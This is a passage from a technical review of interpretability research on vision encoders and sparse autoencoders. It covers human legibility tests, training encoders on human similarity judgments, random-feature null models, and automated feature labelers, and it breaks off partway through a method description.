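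Another measure of localization ranks two of the encoders differently. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matched image patches to features from a language model's SAE and found that DINOv2 placed concepts more accurately than CLIP. Those are different features, and no participant had to work out what they meant. An encoder can apparently represent where things are precisely even if people struggle to predict from examples where its features fire.

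The SAEs are a less likely source of the differences. The researchers trained a second SAE for each encoder from a different random start and counted a feature as stable if it reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share of stable features ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Counting only those features changed the localization scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised encoders stayed ahead. DINOv2 had the largest share of stable features but the lowest localization score, so a stable feature isn't necessarily one that people can interpret.

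### The advantage of training on ImageNet labels

A bigger problem is that the researchers picked features that help a classifier predict ImageNet labels, and the supervised ViTs had already trained on those labels. The last layer of such an encoder is organized around the classes that the test photographs show, so its most important features are likely to concern the object in the picture, which is easy to click on and name. DINOv2 may have features that are just as easy to interpret for things that ImageNet doesn't label, such as lighting or the layout of a room, but this procedure would seldom select them.

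None of the study's checks addresses this. Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to foundation-style training, since it appears in encoders trained with captions and without them. But none of those four encoders learned to predict ImageNet labels. The researchers also suggest that foundation models have developed "superhuman" features that are useful but hard for people to understand, which remains untested. One way to separate the explanations would be to train DINOv2 further on ImageNet labels and repeat both tasks. If its scores rose to ViT-B's level, the labels would probably account for the gap. Another way would be to choose the features using images and labels that none of the encoders had trained on.

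### CLIP as the judge of descriptions

The study uses the same version of CLIP both to score the plausibility of the descriptions and as one of the six encoders under test. CLIP is also a kind of labeler, so a high score means only that CLIP rates the words as a good match for the picture. For example, "striped belly" could score well for a feature that responds to reeds if the cut-out squares also contain a striped bird.

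Colin and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is only a proxy and repeated the scoring with six other models. The two supervised encoders scored highest and SigLIP lowest every time, even when SigLIP was used for scoring. CLIP's features ranked above those of the other foundation models in the original scoring, but below those of both DINO encoders when BLIP was used. All the scoring models learned to match pictures with text, so they may share the same errors. Agreement between participants, which doesn't depend on these models, was also higher for the supervised encoders.

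### Features that are always present

Both tasks use only images on which the feature fires, so participants never have to recognize an image on which it doesn't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) identifies this weakness in tests that use only strongly activating images. Such tests check whether the described concept is present when the unit fires, but not whether the unit fires whenever the concept is present. A feature that fires on only a few kinds of dog could get a high plausibility score for "dog", and people could click on it accurately in every photograph. VGG-16's "animal" dimension looked convincing for much the same reason.

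A stricter task would also include photographs where the feature doesn't fire and ask people, before they click, whether it fires. Some of these photographs should show the same kind of object as the examples, so that participants couldn't answer just by recognizing the object.

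## Does training an encoder on human similarity judgments make its features easier to read?

Among the six encoders that Colin and colleagues tested, those that better matched human judgments of broad similarity tended to have features that were easier to understand. If the closer match makes the features easier to understand, training an encoder on human similarity judgments should too. Researchers can now do this training on a large scale, but they have rarely checked whether people understand the resulting features better.

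### From human choices to ten million triplets

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did the most extensive work of this kind in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They argue that encoders capture similarity much better between closely related things, such as dog breeds, than between distant ones, such as dogs and fish. One supervised ViT-B represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background.

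The 4.7 million human choices from THINGS cover only 1,854 photographs, so the researchers used them to build a "teacher" that could judge other images. They took a SigLIP image encoder, kept it frozen, and learned a matrix *W* and an offset *b* that turn each vector *x* into *Wx* + *b*. As in SPoSE, dot products between the new vectors give a probability for each of the three possible pairs in a triplet. The fitting minimizes

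$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_s \,\|\, q_s\big) + \lambda\,\lVert W - \bar{w} I\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where *q* contains the teacher's probabilities and *p*\* contains the human ones, as estimated by VICE. The KL divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. Because the targets are probabilities, the teacher also learns how divided people would be. The last term, in which *w̄* is the average of *W*'s diagonal entries, pulls *W* towards a uniform rescaling, which would leave every image's nearest neighbors unchanged. The teacher predicted 61.7% of human choices in the test data, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

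The researchers then sorted ImageNet's photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's vectors. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities. They trained the encoder they wanted to align, called the "student", to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty to keep its weights close to their original values.

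Suppose a triplet shows a green lizard, a brown lizard and a fern. The teacher gives the two lizards a probability of 0.7, the green lizard and the fern 0.2, and the brown lizard and the fern 0.1. The student relies on color, so it starts with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the divergence is 0.63. If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.03. No person judged these triplets, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

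### Better agreement at several levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new dataset of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Each triplet contains three images from broadly different categories, three from within one category, or two from one class and one from another. The table shows how often encoders matched the majority's choice and how often one person matched the majority of the others.

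| Triplets | Encoders before training | Encoders after training | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Gains were largest for broad categories, where the trained encoders matched the majority more often than a typical person did. This is possible because the teacher learned from many people's choices, and their average is less erratic than one person's choices. The encoders' uncertainty also became more humanlike. On these triplets, the correlation between that uncertainty and the time people took to answer had ranged from −0.01 to 0.18, and it rose to about 0.5.

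The training also helped with ordinary tasks. When encoders classified images after seeing one labeled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe their work as a step towards more interpretable systems, but these tests measure similarity and accuracy, not whether anyone can understand a feature. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) criticizes this line of research for treating better prediction of human judgments as a proxy for interpretability.

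### What six encoders can show

The six-encoder study compared legibility with several kinds of agreement between encoders and people. NIGHTS is another collection of similarity judgments, about fine visual detail. "Where people look" is the overlap between the image regions that people rely on and those that encoders rely on.

| Agreement with people | Localization | Plausibility | Agreement between descriptions |
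|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Broad categories (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine differences (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Fine differences (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Where people look | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that coarse-grained but not fine-grained alignment predicts legibility. Only the three THINGS correlations are significant, with *p*-values of 0.03 to 0.04, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for fifteen tests. That correction is strict here because the three measures of legibility overlap.

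The paper also labels these figures as Spearman (rank) correlations, but a rank correlation across six encoders without ties can't be 0.84. The nearest possible values are 0.83 and 0.89. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre), a related conference abstract, lists the THINGS scores needed to check this.

| Encoder | Localization (rank) | Agreement with THINGS choices (rank) |
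|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 (1) | 50.6% (2) |
| ViT-S | 80.3 (2) | 47.5% (3) |
| CLIP | 79.7 (3) | 50.7% (1) |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 (4) | 43.3% (4) |
| SigLIP | 71.4 (5) | 40.8% (6) |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 (6) | 41.9% (5) |

The Pearson correlation between these scores is 0.84, so that is probably what the paper reports. The rank correlation is 0.77 (1 − 48/210, because the squared rank differences add up to 8). About one in ten random orderings of six encoders would produce a rank correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. CLIP and DINOv3 differ by only 0.1 points in localization, and swapping them would lower the rank correlation to 0.60.

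The conference abstract isn't independent support. Despite its title, it doesn't involve training an encoder. Its comparison of the six encoders has the same test statistic as the localization results in the longer paper, so it almost certainly describes the same experiment.

The measure of coarse-grained alignment also seems to vary between research teams. On the broad triplets in Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues' supervised ViT-B scored lowest among the untrained students (36.1%) and DINOv2 scored highest (57.4%). In the legibility tasks, a supervised ViT-B came first and DINOv2 came last in localization. For these two encoders, higher alignment would therefore go with lower legibility. The two teams may have used different versions of the encoders or different vectors from them. The correlations are a good reason to run an experiment but weak evidence of what it would find.

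### DINOv2 before and after alignment

The workshop study by Colin and colleagues compares DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the NIGHTS similarity judgments, and includes DINOv3 as a second unaligned encoder. Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on each encoder and gave people the localization task, with 1,677 trials per encoder. They recruited 162 participants and analyzed the responses of the 119 who passed the attention checks.

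| Encoder | Median localization score | Agreement with NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| Aligned DINOv2 | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77.0% |

The aligned encoder scored significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Its improvement over the original DINOv2 was large and brought it to about the same score as the supervised ViT-B, the most legible of the six encoders.

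Training on ImageNet labels isn't necessary for a high score, since the aligned DINOv2 matched ViT-B's score while becoming worse at predicting those labels. Training on the labels could still be why ViT-B scored well.

This result is somewhat surprising because NIGHTS measures fine-grained similarity, which showed no positive relationship with legibility across the six encoders. Their NIGHTS scores, all between 83.5% and 87.8%, may have been too close together to reveal much of a relationship, whereas fine-tuning raised DINOv2 to 95.5%. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have changed something else that makes features easier to find.

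The study has no control that would separate these possibilities. The researchers could fine-tune DINOv2 on the same images with the human answers shuffled, then repeat the task. If legibility rose just as much, the human judgments would not be the cause. Muttenthaler and colleagues did include an unaligned comparison model. When it and the aligned model disagreed about a triplet, every participant agreed with the aligned model more often. This supports the idea that human judgments change the model's similarity structure, but not yet that they make its features more legible.

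### Aligned models have more in common with other models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* offers indirect evidence about this kind of training by comparing nine of Muttenthaler and colleagues' aligned models with the original versions. Average universality, which measures how consistently a model's dimensions recur in other models, was higher in the aligned versions (0.258, up from 0.203) and increased in eight of the nine models. The aligned models' dimensions also predicted more human choices (57.9%, up from 48.0%) and better predicted activity in the monkeys' visual cortex.

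Since people found universal dimensions easier to interpret, the aligned models' dimensions may be easier to interpret too, but nobody showed these new dimensions to raters. The increase in universal dimensions might also come from copying the teacher, an adjusted SigLIP encoder, rather than from the human judgments, because ordinary SigLIP may already share many dimensions with other models. Training the same students with an unadjusted SigLIP teacher would show how much the human data contributed.

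### Human categories or tighter focus?

Alignment could make features easier to read by reorganizing them around human categories. A feature that fired on both green lizards and ferns might then fire only on lizards, a category people can recognize and name. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that alignment reorganized whole encoders in this way, moving images from the same basic-level category closer together and images from different broad categories further apart.

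In the DINOv2 experiment, the evidence fits a change in where features fire better than a reorganization around object categories. Colin and colleagues found that the aligned features covered smaller areas, depended less on the rest of the scene and looked "less visually rich". Focused features were also the easiest to read across the six encoders. A reorganization around object categories should have made the ImageNet classes easier to separate, but accuracy dropped.

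The scoring doesn't produce this gain automatically, because random clicks score lower on a focused heatmap than on a diffuse one. But a change in the mix of features could produce it without making any kind of feature easier to understand. Suppose people average 85 on focused features and 65 on diffuse ones both before and after alignment, but alignment raises the share of focused features from 30% to 90%. The overall average then rises from 71 to 83.

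Researchers could compare equally focused features from the two encoders. If the aligned encoder's features were still easier to locate and describe, focus alone couldn't explain the gain. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their aligned models, so researchers could run the same comparison after coarse-grained training, which the six-encoder results favor. The DINOv2 experiment used only the localization task, but the description task matters too, because people can learn to click on a small, bright spot without recognizing a category in it.

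### Does a more legible feature still explain the decision?

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the fine-tuned encoder's features may not explain what the original does. For example, if DINOv2 recognizes an animal by the background and its aligned version relies on the ears, a clear "ears" feature accurately describes the aligned version but is misleading about the original.

Even for the aligned encoder, the experiment does not show how much of a decision people can understand. Participants saw the three features that mattered most to an ImageNet classifier for each photograph, so these features influence its answers. But if alignment makes features narrower, a decision may depend on more of them. Suppose the top three supply 60% of the score for "rabbit" before alignment and 30% afterwards. People would then understand less of the decision, even though they understood those three features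 better. The study does not report these shares. An SAE also captures only part of the information in the encoder's vectors. In the six-encoder study, it reconstructed 80% of the variance for DINOv2 and 72% for the more legible ViT-B.

Similarity training, like similarity tests, can miss a direction along which the vectors vary only slightly, as the tests did with stripe orientation. An encoder can therefore match human judgments closely and still keep a distinction that people don't make, and a classifier can give that direction a large weight. The penalty that keeps a student's weights near their original values makes such distinctions more likely to remain.

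The same problem arises when researchers train chat models to give humanlike reasons. E and colleagues used the same removal method as Mahner and colleagues to find the THINGS dimension that most affected each human choice. A language model wrote a reason based on that dimension, and the chat model learned to give that reason before the choice. This training brought the chat model's choices closer to people's. Its scores rose by 3 to 4 points on one benchmark of general ability and fell by up to 3.6 on another. But the reasons came from a statistical model and a language model rather than from the people who made the choices, and E and colleagues didn't test whether the chat model's choices depend on the reasons it writes.

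Researchers could test this in both cases by intervening on the model or its input. For a chat model, they could change the property named in its reason and see whether its choice changes accordingly. For an encoder, they could switch off the legible features and measure how often the classifier's answer changes, compared with switching off equally active features that people can't interpret. If alignment improved legibility but reduced the effect of the legible features, the encoder's decisions would be no easier to explain, even though the encoder would be easier to describe.

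## Would random features look just as meaningful?

Colin and colleagues' participants located and described features fairly well, but the study did not include random features for comparison. A high score doesn't by itself show that training made the features meaningful, because random features might score almost as high. Researchers check this with a null model, a random or untrained stand-in that goes through the same test as the real features. If the real features score 0.90 and the stand-in scores 0.50, learning accounts for the difference, but if the stand-in scores 0.87, nearly any set of features would have passed.

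### What to randomize

The conclusion depends on which part of the system researchers replace with random numbers.

| What is random | What stays intact | What a tie with the real features would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | Trained encoder, images | The chosen direction is no more meaningful than others in the same space |
| The SAE's weights | Trained encoder, images | Training the SAE did not improve the score |
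| The encoder's weights | SAE training, images | The score doesn't depend on what the encoder learned |
| The activations themselves | Images only | The score doesn't depend on how features respond to images |

A random direction in a trained encoder may look meaningful because the encoder has learned to group images of birds together. This would weaken the claim that the direction itself represents birds, even though the encoder has learned something about the category.

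### Why the strongest examples look alike

Suppose an encoder represents each photograph with two numbers. Birds cluster around (3, 1), cars around (−2, 2) and plates of food around (0, −3). A random direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives the center of the bird cluster a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The center of the car cluster scores 0.4 and the center of the food cluster −2.4. If each photograph scores within 0.3 of its cluster's center, the nine highest-scoring photographs all show birds. Another random direction, (−0.8, 0.6), gives birds −1.8, cars 2.8 and food −1.8, so its top images all show cars.

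A labeler would call the first direction "birds", which is correct for the top nine images. But every car also scores between 0.1 and 0.7 on it, and the top images don't show this. A real encoder has many more clusters. A random direction will give roughly half of them positive scores, but the top images will come from only a few. Those images look alike because the encoder places similar images close together, not because the direction stands for anything.

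### Random directions in a language model

The clearest test with people comes from work on a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They used about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. Annotators read ten sentences at a time and looked for a shared property, without knowing whether the sentences were the highest-scoring ones or a random selection.

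| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong. On average, they covered 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. With so few sets, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. Both differ from random sentences by much too large a gap to be due to chance.

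The neurons' apparent meanings differed between collections. For one neuron, the top Quora sentences asked what songs mean. The top sentences from a Wikipedia collection described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from the novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

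Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, as the birds and cars do in the example. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40 sets. Only the third cause is strictly labeler projection. The other two produce labels that accurately describe the top sentences but apply only to one collection.

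A few unusual sentences do not explain the result. In the Quora collection, the most distant 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations, but the patterns persisted when the researchers removed them.

Some directions in BERT do have a more stable meaning. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent along each neuron's axis. They did for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in any single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. That 1.9% is small, but well above what chance would produce. Top sentences from one collection can't show which neurons have this property.

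### Rotating the neurons of an image classifier

The geometric argument applies to any vision encoder that places similar images close together. The 82% figure can't be applied to vision encoders, because Bolukbasi and colleagues tested only text. But Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in vision, too, a feature's name can change with the collection of images used.

The best-known null model in vision gave a different result from the one used on BERT. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. They used Network Dissection to count the distinct annotated concepts that at least one unit matched, and found 80% fewer after the rotation. The count fell less when the rotation was smaller.

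The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could reverse it. When the researchers retrained the upper layers, the network classified scenes correctly 51.7% of the time with the rotation and 51.9% without it. AlexNet's neurons therefore align better with annotated concepts than random directions do, even though the random directions together contain the same information.

The difference from BERT probably comes partly from how the features were tested. Zhou and colleagues measured how well units matched the annotations across the whole image collection, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw only the top ten sentences. Some rotated units also had convincing top images. For example, the top image patches for one unit that responded to heads looked highly consistent, but the unit matched the head annotations poorly across the collection.

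The architecture may matter too. AlexNet sets each neuron's negative values to zero, which treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions. The output vectors of BERT and most vision transformers don't go through that step, so their individual entries may be no easier to interpret than random directions.

### Synthetic images can hide what a feature does

Feature visualizations, synthetic images made to activate a feature as strongly as possible, are even more extreme than the photographs that activate it most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that such an image can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs.

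Researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. One unit still responds to feathers in photographs but responds to donuts in synthetic images, so its visualization shows a donut. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method made all 512 visualizations in a layer of another network nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

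Few developers would sabotage a network this way, so the researchers also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations from a class's visualization with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat lacks the texture of real fur. But InceptionV1's middle layers already respond to parts of objects, and a good visualization of a cat should activate the same units there as a photograph does.

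Geirhos and colleagues also prove that someone who knows a feature's maximum and minimum can predict very little about the rest of its behavior. For example, two features could both reach 10 on the same synthetic image and 0 on the same gray square, while a photograph of a beak activates the first at 9 and the second at 1. From the extremes alone, one can do no better than guess 5 for the photograph. The proof covers neural networks in general, so a better method of generating the images wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

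### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

SAE features need null models of their own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three. Each restricts either the directions that detect features or the ones that rebuild the vector:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the rebuilding directions are random and never change. Training still adjusts the detecting directions.
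- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the rebuilding directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the detecting directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the rebuilding directions.

The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 features for every entry in the model's vectors, or 73,728 features for Gemma.

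In the interpretability test, a language model described 200 features of each SAE from the texts that activated them most. A second copy of the model then used each description to predict which of 100 new texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, at varying strengths, so guessing would score 0.50. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline about 0.87.

Two other tests gave similarly close results. In the probing test, researchers pick the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measure its accuracy. In the editing test, they replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives the results for BatchTopK, one type of SAE, in a middle layer of Gemma.

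| SAE | Variance reconstructed | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure. The headline probing score (0.69) comes from the Frozen Decoder, and the headline editing score (0.73) comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But the margins were often small, and these tests are weak evidence that the features are real because using random parts lowers the scores so little.

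The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The interpretability test is based on when a feature fires, which is learned in both decoder baselines. Only the Frozen Encoder uses random directions to determine when features fire, and it did much worse on this test, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. So the close scores of 0.87 and 0.90 don't show that people or models find random firing patterns as meaningful as learned ones.

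The Soft-Frozen Decoder has learned content in its rebuilding directions as well. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given true feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out a lucky start, but the learned part could still account for much of the decoder's scores. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score then fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so learned directions can't account for most of either score.

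The editing result has a simpler explanation. A training procedure chooses which features to swap, and some combination of the 73,728 features will probably carry the information about countries even if no single feature stands for "country". Shi and colleagues note that frozen dictionaries do worse than trained ones when tests of control over a specific task allow only a few edits.

An SAE can also reconstruct its input well without recovering most of the underlying features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tried reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates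 SAEs, not as evidence that SAEs don't work.

### Untrained dictionaries for CLIP

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP. For each feature, they displayed images from several points in its activation range, not just the top. In two of the layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but in the other two, many were ambiguous. They inspected only a few features by eye and did not compute a score.

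Klotz and colleagues more systematically compared trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and completely random activations, using CLIP's vectors for bird photographs and everyday scenes.

| Measure | What happened without training |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score (how alike a feature's activating images are) | Barely changed |
| Preservation of each image's nearest neighbors | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones, lower for random activations |
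| Match with annotations | Fell clearly |
| Response to edited images (TAPAScore) | Fell to nearly zero |

The monosemanticity score barely changed even when the activations had no connection to the images. The geometry of CLIP can't explain that, because random activations don't select neighboring images. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all the features of an SAE, which the score's designers did not intend, so the score might still be useful for comparing individual features.

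The untrained SAE's high neighbor score is less surprising, because random projections tend to keep nearby vectors close together. A trained SAE, by contrast, may separate similar images by giving them different features. How well an SAE preserves neighborhoods is therefore a poor measure of whether its features are meaningful.

The edited images expose chance matches most clearly. A random feature may happen to fire on many birds with striped bellies, but there is no reason to expect its activation to move in the right direction when an edit changes the stripes.

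Random parts barely reduced performance in the editing test on Gemma, but randomness eliminated it in the edited-image test on CLIP. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Gemma test changes the features and checks the model's answer, while the CLIP test changes the image and checks features that the researchers have already matched to an attribute. Klotz and colleagues also used a completely untrained SAE. Applying their test to the Soft-Frozen Decoder would show whether the test can also detect partly random dictionaries.

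### Random networks can have meaningful features

All these comparisons keep the encoder's trained weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomized Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained ordinary SAEs on them. They either used the weights from before training or replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

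A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether each feature fires on marked words in a text. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that a similar score distinguished trained from random single-layer networks.

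As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores fell nearly to chance, which helps explain the overlap. The random networks had done well because their inputs still contained structure.

A random network can preserve such structure. Suppose an input vector is the sum of two parts, *x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ show how strongly each part is present. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

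$$Wx = f_1(Wd_1) + f_2(Wd_2).$$

The directions change, but each part is present in the same inputs as before, so an SAE can still find it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which complicate the sum. In Heap and colleagues' simulations, random networks sometimes made their outputs easier to split into a few parts than their inputs were. The researchers leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in Pythia.

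In the random networks, most features fired on one word or a few words. A labeler who calls such a feature "the word 'river'" is right, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. This is a strong reply to the claim that labelers must be inventing the meaning they find in random features. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of words, but the interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

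The same should hold for simple properties of images. Patches that are mostly red have similar color values, so even a random vision encoder will give them similar vectors, and an SAE may find a "red" feature. The agreement among untrained networks in the 162-model study fits this explanation. The explanation is much less plausible for a "beagle" feature. A beagle seen from the front and one seen from the side have very different pixels, so an encoder has to learn to group them.

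The positions of pieces in a chess game are a good example of a property that a network must compute. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on language models that read lists of chess moves. The lists don't give the position of every piece, so a random network can't simply pass that information on. SAE features from a trained model could reconstruct the positions with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model. But pieces still on their starting squares can inflate the score. An early layer of the trained model scored 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

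### Which tests separate the explanations

A feature's top images and synthetic images can look convincing whether the feature matches a human concept, tracks a regularity of the image set, or only seems meaningful to the person labeling it. Measuring the feature's agreement with annotations across a whole collection is a better check on the labeler's projection, provided that researchers subtract the score of random features. But a feature that responds to the reeds behind striped birds would also score higher than random features, so researchers still need new or edited images to distinguish a shared concept from a regularity of the image set.

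Randomizing the encoder tests whether a feature's match with a human category required learning, not whether the match exists. A "red" feature in an untrained encoder could respond to new and edited images just as people would expect. It would then distinguish red from other colors as people do, even though it was not learned.

Researchers could use Klotz and colleagues' edited images to test both questions if they also randomized CLIP and trained a new SAE on the randomized model. The scores below are invented.

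| Feature | Trained CLIP, trained SAE | Trained CLIP, untrained SAE | Random CLIP, trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red plumage" | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| "Striped belly" | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Both labels pass the usual comparison with an untrained SAE. The last column would show that most of the score for "red plumage" comes from the colors in the photographs, while the score for "striped belly" depends on something CLIP learned.

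## What do automatic labelers and scores add of their own?

Edited images can show that a label is wrong, but researchers need a label to test first. A dictionary has thousands of features, so researchers usually use other AI models to name them, and often to score them too. Those models have their own vocabularies and tendencies, which can affect a feature's name or score.

### Three ways to name a feature

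The simplest method uses CLIP to pick a name from a fixed list. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) average CLIP's vectors for about 30 images that strongly activate a unit and choose the closest word on the list. Before choosing, they subtract the similarity to an empty sentence template, and they give no name if the best match is weak. Colin and colleagues used CLIP in a similar way to score human-written descriptions.

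A labeling method that picks names from a list can't return a name that isn't on it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit in an image classifier that responds to scenery with several trees. One such method named it "cedar of Lebanon", but generated pictures of that tree activated the unit at only 7% of its maximum. After the researchers added "natural forest setting" to the list, the method chose that instead, and the figure rose to 25%.

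The second method writes a caption for the top images. MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the description *d* that maximizes

$$\log p(d \mid \text{regions}) - \log p(d),$$

where the regions are the parts of images that activate the unit. The second term penalizes phrases that would suit almost any picture, such as "an object". No list limits the answer, but the captioner can only mention what it has learned to notice and put into words.

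In the third method, researchers show a multimodal chat model a grid of top images and ask what they have in common. This is the most flexible of the three methods, but the question implies that the images do have something in common.

### Model-written descriptions and human labels

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compares this third method with people. Three multimodal models described the 1,059 dimensions that human raters had labeled, using the same 64 images for each. Two language models then used these descriptions to score how semantic and how visual each dimension was, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a yes, so each dimension fell into one of the raters' four options: "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither".

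The resulting labels matched the human majority for 52% of the dimensions, not far below the 57% rate at which random halves of the raters typically agreed with each other. The match rate also depends on the cutoff. For example, a dimension for food scored 0.89 for semantic content and 0.49 for visual content, so it was labeled "semantic", in agreement with eight of nine raters. A visual score 0.02 higher would have changed the label to "both" and produced a mismatch. Without the cutoff, the semantic scores correlated at 0.76 with the share of raters who saw a common kind of object, and the visual scores correlated at 0.54 with the share who saw a common appearance.

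These figures measure agreement on the type of label, not its content. A model that labeled a food dimension "furniture" would still count as agreeing with people that the dimension is semantic.

A model that has to give an answer can produce a label even for an illegible dimension. For one such dimension, all ten raters chose "neither" and two of the models found no common theme, but the third wrote that many of the images emphasize "a single colorful, easily recognizable subject". That description fits a large share of the photographs in THINGS, so it doesn't distinguish this dimension from others. A researcher who used only that model would have had a plausible label for it.

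### Explaining a feature, then simulating it

A labeler's answer is more trustworthy if someone can use it to predict when the feature fires. Researchers had already automated this test for language models, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in five steps:

1. Train an SAE on an encoder's patch vectors.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model, caption each cell.
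3. Take the ten images that most activate a feature. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions for five of them, along with the feature's strength in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemma writes one sentence about what the feature responds to.
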